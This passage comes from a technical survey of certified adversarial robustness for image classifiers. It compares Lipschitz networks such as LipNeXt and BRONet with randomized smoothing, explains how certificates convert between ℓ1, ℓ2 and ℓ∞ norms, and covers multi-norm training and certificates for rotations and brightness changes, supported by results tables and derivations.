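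The full series takes too long to compute at every step, but large networks learn in small steps, so A is usually small and two to four terms after I are enough. For a rotation of 0.03 radians in a plane, stopping at A²/2 stretches distances by about one part in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so after each pass through the training images, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

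Image networks also have to combine information from neighbouring positions. Most use convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum over a small window. Orthogonal convolutions take a lot of computation, and BRONet computes its own with Fourier transforms. LipNeXt has no convolutions, and a one-dimensional example shows why. If a convolution on a row of values x₁, x₂, … returns a·xᵢ + b·xᵢ₋₁, the squared length of the result contains 2ab times the sum of all products xᵢxᵢ₋₁. That sum depends on the picture, so the convolution can preserve the length of every picture only if a or b is zero. *LipNeXt* extends this result to two dimensions, where a convolution that treats each channel separately and has a small window compared with the image preserves all lengths only if it shifts the picture, possibly with a reversed sign.

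LipNeXt therefore only shifts values from one position to the next. At each layer, a quarter of the channels (the numbers stored at each position) move one step, split equally among the four directions, and the rest stay where they are. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, so the shift affects different combinations of them at every layer. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

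The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This never moves two numbers farther apart, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1. ReLU has the same constant but maps all negative numbers to zero, whereas the absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. It still maps 0.5 and −0.5 to the same number, so different inputs can end up closer together, and around many images the scores change more slowly than the worst case used to compute the certificate.

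### Model size and generated data on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for the three networks. Each row describes a single network tested at all three ℓ2 radii. In the lower three rows, training also used images from a diffusion model, about 4 million for BRONet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
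| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Its developers attribute the drop to robust overfitting, meaning that with only 50,000 training images, a large network learns margins that do not carry over to new images.

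Generated data mainly helps at large radii. It adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy to the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, and 11.6 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Doubling the network's size when generated data is already in use mainly helps on clean images and at small radii. It adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy, 2.5 points of certified accuracy at the smallest radius and less than one point at each of the other two.

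The choice of orthogonal layer matters less than either. BRONet's developers tested seven kinds of layer in nearly the same architecture, all trained with generated data. Clean accuracies ranged from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracies at 108/255 from 52.2% to 54.5%. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) warns that larger models and longer training often improve results by themselves, which makes published methods hard to compare. The fairest comparison in the table is between BRONet and the smallest LipNeXt, which have nearly the same size and clean accuracy. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher by 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points at the three radii.

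*LipNeXt* reports no accuracy under attack, so BRONet is a better guide to how much these certificates understate robustness. On TinyImageNet at 36/255, a BRONet with 41.0% clean accuracy classifies 36.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack and has certificates for 29.2%. At 108/255, the figures are 27.5% and 12.3%, so more than half of the images it classifies correctly under attack have no certificate. The bound assumes that the margin shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the edge of the ball, and any error in that assumption grows with distance.

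### Trading clean accuracy for a larger radius

Among networks trained without generated data, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and the lowest clean accuracy. Much of this comes from the training target. Prach and Lampert subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the correct class has to lead by that offset before the loss treats the image as correctly classified. They trained a small AOL network with five offsets, adjusting one other loss setting in proportion. The first column below converts each offset into the radius it would certify.

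| Radius demanded in training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Raising the demand from 1/4 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 7 points and raises accuracy at 108/255 by about 15 points. Raising it beyond 4 lowers accuracy at every radius. AOL's entries in the earlier table come from networks trained with a demand of 1, more than twice the largest radius in that table. Its lead at 108/255 is therefore weak evidence that its layers are better than LipNeXt's.

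A 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a wide margin. In one test by BRONet's developers, no margin exceeded 2.0, which limits the certified radius to 1.41. They designed a loss that puts less weight on images once their margins are large, so more of the network's capacity is left for the others. On ImageNet, this loss raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-10, the network with 68 million parameters gained slightly at the two smaller radii and lost half a percentage point at 108/255.

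### Two billion parameters on ImageNet

The LipNeXt paper compares two ImageNet networks, trained separately for radii of 36/255 and 1, with BRONet and with LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
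| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

No single network reaches both 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. Training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, and the network trained for 36/255 would probably do much worse than 22.4% at radius 1, as the AOL networks with small offsets did.

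At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than a BRONet that is about 23 times smaller but was trained with two million generated images. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at radius 1, although the only model compared with it there has 51 million parameters. LipNeXt is practical to train at its size because its operations are simple and remain stable in low-precision arithmetic. On eight H100 processors, a pass through the training images takes 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

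A further experiment measured how model size affects certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The number of parameters roughly doubles with each row below. One series of models has 32 layers and grows wider, and the other has 2,048 channels and grows deeper.

| Parameters | Width (32 layers) | Certified | Depth (2,048 channels) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
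| 128 million | 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Each doubling through width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Depth appears to stop helping after 64 layers, but the evidence is shaky. *LipNeXt* lists the network with 128 layers and 2,048 channels again in a comparison of billion-parameter designs, this time with a certified accuracy of 28.9% instead of 26.8%. If the higher figure is right, the last doubling of depth added two points. With either figure, a billion-parameter network does better with 32 wide layers than with 128 narrower ones.

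### Deterministic and smoothed certificates at radius 1

At the same ℓ2 radius, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 37% for the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues in 2019 and 64% for those of Hedayatnia and colleagues in 2025. Pretraining explains part of the difference. Recent smoothing methods build on existing diffusion models and image classifiers, whereas a Lipschitz network must satisfy its constraint from the start of training and so cannot start from the weights of an ordinary network. LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone, and the paper leaves training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

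But Cohen and colleagues had no pretrained denoiser either, and they still certified about 15 points more than LipNeXt. Another likely reason for the gap is that LipNeXt limits the steepness of every layer, whereas smoothing lets the base classifier change abruptly and limits only the steepness of its average output over noisy copies of the input. Size alone is unlikely to close the gap. Going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1, and if each further doubling added the same, LipNeXt would need roughly five trillion parameters to reach 37%.

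In return, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic instead of probabilistic, and each takes only one run of the network, whereas smoothing with 100,000 votes takes nearly two minutes per image. A system that has to certify every input as it arrives may have time only for certificates like LipNeXt's.

The computation smoothing requires also limits how precisely researchers can measure its certified accuracy. According to *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), they typically test it on 1% of the validation set, or 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. They can test a Lipschitz network on all 50,000 images, which reduces the error to about 0.2 points. The two-point error can easily hide the difference between two smoothing methods, but it is much too small to explain smoothing's lead over LipNeXt.

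## Carrying a certificate from one norm to another

Smoothed classifiers and most Lipschitz networks come with ℓ2 certificates, while certified training mostly produces ℓ∞ certificates. Comparing them requires finding the largest ball of one kind that fits inside a ball of the other. The result depends on d, the number of values in an image, and the conversion can lose much of the guarantee.

### Which balls contain which

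Suppose an attacker may change each of an input's d values by at most ε, so the change has ℓ∞ size at most ε. Its ℓ2 size is the square root of a sum of d squares, each at most ε², so it is at most ε√d, with equality when every value changes by the full ε. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes up to size r/√d, and beyond that size some changes fall outside it.

In the other direction, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, a certificate of radius ε covers changes only up to ε, whatever the size of the image, because an ℓ2 change can be concentrated in a single value. Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ and back therefore loses most of it. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 covers 8/255 in ℓ∞, which covers only 0.031 in ℓ2. Going from ℓ2 to ℓ1 leaves the radius unchanged, because the ℓ2 size of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 size.

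The last three columns give the ℓ2 radius that covers each ℓ∞ radius.

| Dataset | d | √d | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28.0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388.0 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

According to *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), ℓ∞ guarantees for smoothed classifiers typically come from this conversion. An 8-bit image cannot change by less than one brightness step, so an ImageNet certificate with an ℓ2 radius below 1.52 gives no useful guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks. LipNeXt's certificates at radius 1 cover only two thirds of a step.

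A linear classifier shows when the conversion is exact. Suppose it chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, and the score has size m at some image. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the exact radii for such classifiers:

ℓ2 radius = m / ‖w‖₂  and  ℓ∞ radius = m / ‖w‖₁

If all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude, ‖w‖₁ is 55.4 times ‖w‖₂, and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives the true ℓ∞ radius. If only one weight is nonzero, the two radii are equal, and the conversion understates the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of 55.4. The ℓ2 radius alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

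### Smoothing against certified training

On CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and at this size the two approaches have similar certified accuracy. The diffusion-based classifier's 70.7% at a radius of 0.5 exceeds AD-CERT's 65.08%, but other smoothed classifiers do less well. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 53.3% at 0.5 for SmoothMix, a method of training networks for smoothing. Interpolating between the paper's reported radii gives about 56% at 0.43.

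Guaranteeing robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 through an ℓ2 certificate requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. SmoothMix certifies only 17.0% of inputs at 1.75, even with the best of three noise levels. AD-CERT and SortNet each certify more than twice as many at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, with 35.84% and 40.39% respectively.

An ℓ2 ball large enough to cover the ℓ∞ ball also contains attacks the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make. For example, an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 1.74 can change all three color values of a pixel from 0 to 1, which turns it from black to white. A smoothed classifier certified at that radius has to withstand this change as well.

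High dimension is not the only cause of the gap, because the gap is even wider on MNIST, which has the fewest values per image of the four datasets. AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of the digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 2.8 to cover that ℓ∞ radius, and SmoothMix certifies at most 12.2% of the digits at 2.8. An ℓ2 attacker with that budget can turn nearly eight pixels from black to white, which may be enough to redraw part of a digit.

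On ImageNet, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 3.04 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2/255. The denoising method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of 100 test images at a radius of 3.0. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. Smoothing with 100,000 samples certifies a radius of at most 3.81σ, even when every vote agrees, so the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white. The smoothing results in the previous sections use noise levels up to 1.0.

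### Why other noise distributions do not help

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees in other norms, and they were right for ℓ1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used noise spread uniformly over a cube and certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 and 25% at 4.0, compared with 40% and 14% for the previous best method, which used Laplace noise. A training method that encourages stable predictions under noise raised their figures to 55% and 39%.

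Three groups proved in 2020 that this hope is false for ℓ∞. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the shortest proof. It applies when the noise is drawn independently for each of the d values from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ.

One possible base classifier adds up all the values in an image and returns "panda" if the total is less than s above that of the original photograph, and "gibbon" otherwise, with s set so that it returns "panda" on a share p of the noisy copies. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the total rises by εd. Once εd exceeds s, most noisy copies lie above the threshold and the smoothed classifier returns "gibbon". A certificate computed from p alone must also hold for this base classifier, so its ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed s/d.

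It remains to bound s. The sum of the noise has a standard deviation of σ√d. By Chebyshev's inequality, a share of at most dσ²/s² of the sums lies at a distance of s or more from zero, and by symmetry half of these lie above s. So 1 − p is at most dσ²/(2s²), which means that s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p)). Dividing by d gives

ℓ∞ radius ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p))

The threshold grows only with √d, while the attacker's total push grows with d. For an ImageNet photograph with p = 99% at σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.3 brightness steps. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.76 steps, so other noise of this kind can at most roughly triple the radius. Kumar and colleagues also found that the shape of the noise distribution has almost no effect on p for a fixed σ on CIFAR-10.

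Uniform noise over a cube is the best choice for ℓ1 but a very poor one for ℓ∞. A small shift in every value moves most of the noisy copies out of the original cube, so the ℓ∞ radius is always below 2√3σ/d. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, that limit is 0.003 of a brightness step.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independent noise. They prove that any noise distribution that certifies an ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the coordinates. They conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is almost optimal.

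The theorem establishes how the noise must grow with dimension, but not exactly how much is needed when the noise is dependent. For example, if a certificate at radius 8/255 on ImageNet is required whenever the top class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the theorem implies a typical standard deviation of at least 0.61. Gaussian noise needs about 18, roughly 30 times as much.

Yang and colleagues have the most general result, which lets the noise distribution vary from image to image. They treat smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions, and use a theorem about how much such a map must distort distances. They require the smoothed decision to be stable within the certified radius. They also require images at least a distance of 1 apart to remain distinguishable after noise is added, meaning that for any such pair, some base classifier gives noticeably different vote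 shares. Under these conditions the ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d.

### What the theorems leave open

All three results concern certificates that use only the class probabilities under noise and hold for every base classifier. They show that a better noise distribution cannot avoid the √d loss for these certificates. They do not show that any particular smoothed classifier is vulnerable, since a real network does not simply add up pixel values. They also do not apply to certified training or SortNet, whose proofs use the weights or structure of the network.

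Yang and colleagues' requirement about distinguishable images is quite strong in ℓ∞, although they call it very mild. Two images are a distance of 1 apart if even a single value differs by the full range from 0 to 1, and most image classifiers can safely ignore such a difference.

A classifier can first average each 7×7 block of an ImageNet photograph, which leaves a 32×32 image. An average can't change by more than the largest change in its block, so an attack that changes each pixel of the photograph by at most 8/255 also changes each pixel of the small image by at most 8/255. To cover this attack, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on the small image, instead of 12.2 on the photograph. The loss from converting between norms therefore depends on the resolution at which the classifier works, which can be much lower than that of the photograph. However, averaging removes detail, and recognising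 1,000 classes in noisy 32×32 images is hard.

Few researchers have tried to reduce the loss in practice. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) singles out two attempts, reducing the dimension of the data before smoothing and the double sampling of Li and colleagues.

### Certificates that use more information

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, measure both the class probability at the image and how fast it changes nearby. The standard ℓ2 radius assumes the worst case, a flat decision boundary, where the probability changes as fast as Gaussian smoothing allows. A smaller measured gradient rules that case out and allows a larger radius. If all the higher derivatives were also known, only one smoothed classifier would fit them, and the certificate would be exact wherever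 the top class has a probability above one half. The impossibility theorems therefore cannot extend to certificates that use derivatives.

The difficulty is that estimating the full gradient takes about 10 billion votes per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. At the 108 seconds per 100,000 votes quoted earlier for ImageNet, a trillion votes would take one graphics processor 34 years.

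Mohapatra and colleagues avoid most of this work by estimating only the size of the gradient in suitable norms. ℓ∞ certificates require its ℓ1 norm, however, and the number of votes needed to estimate that still grows with d, so in practice their ℓ∞ radius is still the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. With four million votes per image on CIFAR-10, they obtained a slightly larger one. Their gains were marginal for ℓ2 attacks but larger for ℓ1 attacks and for attacks on a single colour channel.

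Double sampling adds a second vote under a different noise distribution, for example one limited to small noise. Suppose the base classifier never errs on the noisy copies closest to the photograph. The second vote then rules out a flat boundary, which would put some of those copies on the wrong side. Under this assumption, and with noise that makes small changes more likely than Gaussian noise does, Li and colleagues prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any resolution, or 2.6 brightness steps for σ = 0.5.

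However, no finite number of votes can show that a classifier never errs, and sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with √d. With 100,000 votes split between the two distributions, double sampling raised SmoothMix's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.3% to 55.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and from 17.0% to 18.7% at 1.75. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 3.0 rose from 8.5% to 10.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training does as well as or slightly better without the second vote.

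### Splitting the image

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two interleaved smaller ones. (Sun and colleagues use the same name for their unrelated method of choosing σ.) Each half has its own classifier and its own noise, and the final decision depends on the average of the two sets of class probabilities. If the correct class has probability p₁ on one half and p₂ on the other, the certified ℓ2 radius is

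R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The factor 1/√2 arises because the attacker does best by dividing the budget equally between the halves. If p₁ and p₂ both equal the p of an ordinary smoothed classifier, R is √2 times that classifier's radius.

But each classifier sees only half of the pixels under the same noise, so its votes will often be more evenly split. For a linear classifier with evenly spread weights, each half is 1/√2 times as far from its decision boundary, which exactly cancels the gain. The method helps when neighbouring pixels are so similar that half of them carry nearly all the information.

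Xia and colleagues say that the ordinary ℓ2 radius shrinks as 1/√d and that theirs shrinks more slowly. But their plot sets σ to 1/√d, so the noise gets weaker as the image grows. For a fixed σ, the ordinary ℓ2 radius need not shrink, and splitting the image into equal halves improves their upper bound by a constant factor of about √2. Converting to ℓ∞ still loses a factor of √d.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, splitting raised certified accuracy from 43.4% to 50.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and from 26.1% to 34.5% at 0.75. It also raised accuracy at radius zero, from 75.3% to 83.4%. The factor of √2 cannot explain that gain, so much of the advantage probably comes from more accurate votes.

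Dhar and colleagues also present their own method, HyCAS. They certify it in ℓ2 but attack it in ℓ∞, so its certified accuracy is not a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. HyCAS certifies 56.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but this guarantee covers ℓ∞ attacks of only up to 2.3 brightness steps.

### Guarantees in several norms at once

Attackers of a deployed classifier may choose which norm bounds their perturbations. The threat model is then the union of several norm balls, and an image counts as certified only if a verifier can prove it robust in each ball.

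Smoothing has trouble carrying a certificate from one norm to another because the best noise differs between norms. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise gives poor ℓ1 certificates and uniform noise gives poor ℓ2 certificates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) starts from these two kinds of noise to seek guarantees in both norms.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) extends certified training to the union of an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 ball. Its version of SABR runs one attack in the ℓ∞ ball and another in the ℓ2 ball, and computes an interval loss around each attacked image. The simplest variant, CURE-Max, trains on the larger of the two losses.

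CURE-Scratch also pushes the margin bounds for the two norms towards each other on images that the network can already certify in one norm. It combines the certified training update with the part of an ordinary update that points in the same direction. CURE-Finetune starts from a network trained for ℓ∞ alone and trains it for a fifth as many epochs as CURE-Scratch.

The table gives clean and certified accuracies for CIFAR-10.

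| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The networks trained for one norm have almost no guarantee in the others, as the conversions suggest. The zeros may only mean that the verifier failed, because the ℓ2 network was not trained to keep its bounds tight over the much larger ℓ∞ ball.

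Covering all three norms lowers certified accuracy mostly in ℓ2 and ℓ1. Compared with each norm's specialist, CURE-Scratch is 2.1 points lower in ℓ∞, 28.4 in ℓ2 and 43.8 in ℓ1. Its clean accuracy is close to that of the ℓ∞ specialist but 29 points below that of the ℓ2 specialist. CURE-Finetune certifies three percentage points more images in all three norms at once than CURE-Scratch, but its clean accuracy is 9.3 points lower. Nearly every image it certifies in ℓ∞ is also certified in the other two norms, so raising the combined score would require certifying more images in ℓ∞.

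The loss in accuracy is much smaller on MNIST, with radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1.0 in ℓ2 and 2.0 in ℓ1. CURE-Scratch certifies 70.5% of the digits in all three norms, compared with 38.5% for the network trained for ℓ∞ alone. Its certified accuracy in ℓ∞ is 2.7 points lower than that network's, and its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower.

On TinyImageNet, training for several norms even seems to improve certified accuracy in ℓ∞. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, a variant that applies the ℓ∞ loss to half of each batch and the ℓ2 loss to the other half certifies 25.9% of images, against 19.4% for the model trained only for ℓ∞. However, all but one of the certified accuracies that Jiang and colleagues report for this dataset are multiples of 1/170, which suggests that they tested only about 170 images. Each figure would then have a standard error of about three percentage points. AD-CERT, which is also trained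 only for ℓ∞, certifies 28.19% at the same radius.

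## Rotated, shifted and relit images

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values, but the angle alone describes the whole change. A geometric threat model lets the attacker rotate, shift, scale or shear an image, and a photometric one lets the attacker change its brightness, contrast or sharpness. The perturbation radius is then measured in degrees, pixels or per cent.

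*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that rotations and shifts fool leading image classifiers, and that training on randomly altered copies gives relatively little protection. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) tested an ordinary network with 88.6% clean accuracy on small CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell to 65.4% when an attacker could choose any rotation of up to 10° in either direction, and to 21.4% when the limit was 30°.

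### One degree in pixel distance

Suppose a 32×32 colour picture is black on the left half and white on the right, and an attacker rotates it by an angle θ about its centre. A program computes each pixel of the rotated picture by rotating the pixel's position back into the original and applying bilinear interpolation, which averages the four nearest pixels and gives more weight to closer ones. In a row h pixels above or below the centre, the boundary moves sideways by h·sin θ pixels, so for small angles one pixel in that row changes by a fraction h·sin θ of the full brightness range. The rows lie at h = 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 15.5. Summing the squared changes over all 32 rows and three colour channels, ignoring the corners, and taking the square root gives an ℓ2 change of about 90 × sin θ.

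Rotating the image by one degree changes it by 1.6 in ℓ2 distance, and rotating it by three degrees changes it by 4.7. At one degree, the largest change to a single pixel value is 69 brightness steps. The CIFAR-10 certificates in the previous sections reach ℓ2 radii of about 2 and ℓ∞ radii of eight brightness steps.

An ℓ2 ball of radius 4.7 would cover the three-degree rotation, but it also contains images in which every value has moved by 21 steps, each up or down as the attacker chooses. To be certified on the whole ball, a classifier would have to keep its prediction on all of these images, even though this attacker can only rotate. The rotated images form a curve through a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a certificate in degrees has to cover only that curve. A program can check the curve at closely spaced angles, provided it can also rule out a change of prediction between them.

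### Two lines for every pixel

DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the rotation angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe et al., 2026) presents a faster version, Super-DeepG, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

For the lower line, the program computes the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and picks the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap. The true value may dip below the line between samples, so the program bounds how fast the gap can change. In one CIFAR-10 test, the largest such rate was 22.2 per radian, or 0.39 of the full brightness range per degree. The program then cuts the interval of angles into equal pieces and measures the gap at the middle of each. Elsewhere in a piece, the gap can be smaller by at most the rate times half the piece's width, so the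 program lowers the line enough to allow for that. On a 1° interval, this allowance could be as large as 0.19 with a single piece, but it is at most 0.0001 with about 1,900 pieces.

The lines then go into a linear verifier such as CROWN. All the pixels depend on the same angle, so opposite effects of the angle can cancel in the bound, as x₂ did in the two-neuron network.

A line fits a curve well only over a short stretch, so the program also splits the full range of angles and proves each interval separately. On 100 MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, Super-DeepG certified 86% with intervals of 6° and 98% with intervals of 1°. The network's clean accuracy is also 98%, so this is the highest certified accuracy possible. Splitting works this well because rotation has only one parameter. Intervals of 1° require 60 proofs per image, whereas halving the range of every pixel value in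 a CIFAR-10 image would require 2³⁰⁷² proofs.

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65% of 100 images on a network with a clean accuracy of 74%. It took 7.6 seconds per image, while DeepG took 2,390 seconds for the same result. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG cannot use a graphics processor.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on splitting even more heavily. Its verifier uses plain intervals, which are loose but fast enough to let it cut a 20° range into 100,000 parts. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for this verifier, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 63.2% on 10,000 images, at about a second per image. On the network without that training, certified accuracy was at most 23%, however finely the verifier split the range.

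Larger images remain difficult for deterministic methods. On a TinyImageNet network with 59% clean accuracy and no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°.

### Noise on the brightness instead of the pixels

Transformation-specific smoothing, the method of Li, Rimanic and colleagues, randomises the transformation where possible. For example, a classifier can vote on copies of a photograph whose brightness has been shifted by random amounts drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An attacker who adds b to every pixel only moves the mean of that Gaussian by b, so the Gaussian smoothing theorem applies with brightness in place of distance. The certified shift is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning class's share of the votes. With σ = 0.3 and p = 99%, it is 0.70 of the full brightness range, which on an ImageNet photograph has an ℓ2 size of about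 270.

The argument needs transformations that compose, meaning that one applied after another equals a single transformation of the same kind. Adding 0.2 to every pixel and then 0.3 is the same as adding 0.5. Gaussian blur composes too, because the squared radii of successive blurs add up. An attacker can only add blur, so the noise should be one-sided. If the random squared radius follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, an attack of size α makes any set of copies at most e^(α/μ) times as likely. The wrong answers, which had a share of 1 − p, stay below one half for every

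α < μ × ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

With μ = 10 and p = 99%, the guarantee covers squared radii up to 39. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, exponential noise gave a larger average certified radius for blur than uniform or Gaussian-shaped noise of equal variance.

The brightness certificate assumes that pixel values may leave the range from 0 to 1. Cameras clip values to that range, so brightness changes no longer compose. For example, brightening a pixel at 0.8 by 0.4 gives 1.0, and then darkening it by 0.4 gives 0.6 rather than the original 0.8. The certificate therefore does not cover overexposed images.

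### Why rotations need a second argument

Interpolated transformations also don't compose, so applying two in a row gives a different image from applying the single combined transformation. Shifting a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but a single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Rotation and scaling have the same problem. For example, rotating a photograph by 15° twice blurs it, so the result differs from one rotation by 30°.

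Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) identified this obstacle in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* and bounded the interpolation error in several ways, with guarantees of different strength. According to Li, Rimanic and colleagues, the paper's ImageNet guarantee held only against randomly drawn angles.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues return to ordinary pixel noise to certify a range of rotations. They rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles and certify an ℓ2 radius around each result. The interpolation error is the largest distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these N images. If this error is within the smallest certified radius, the whole range is certified.

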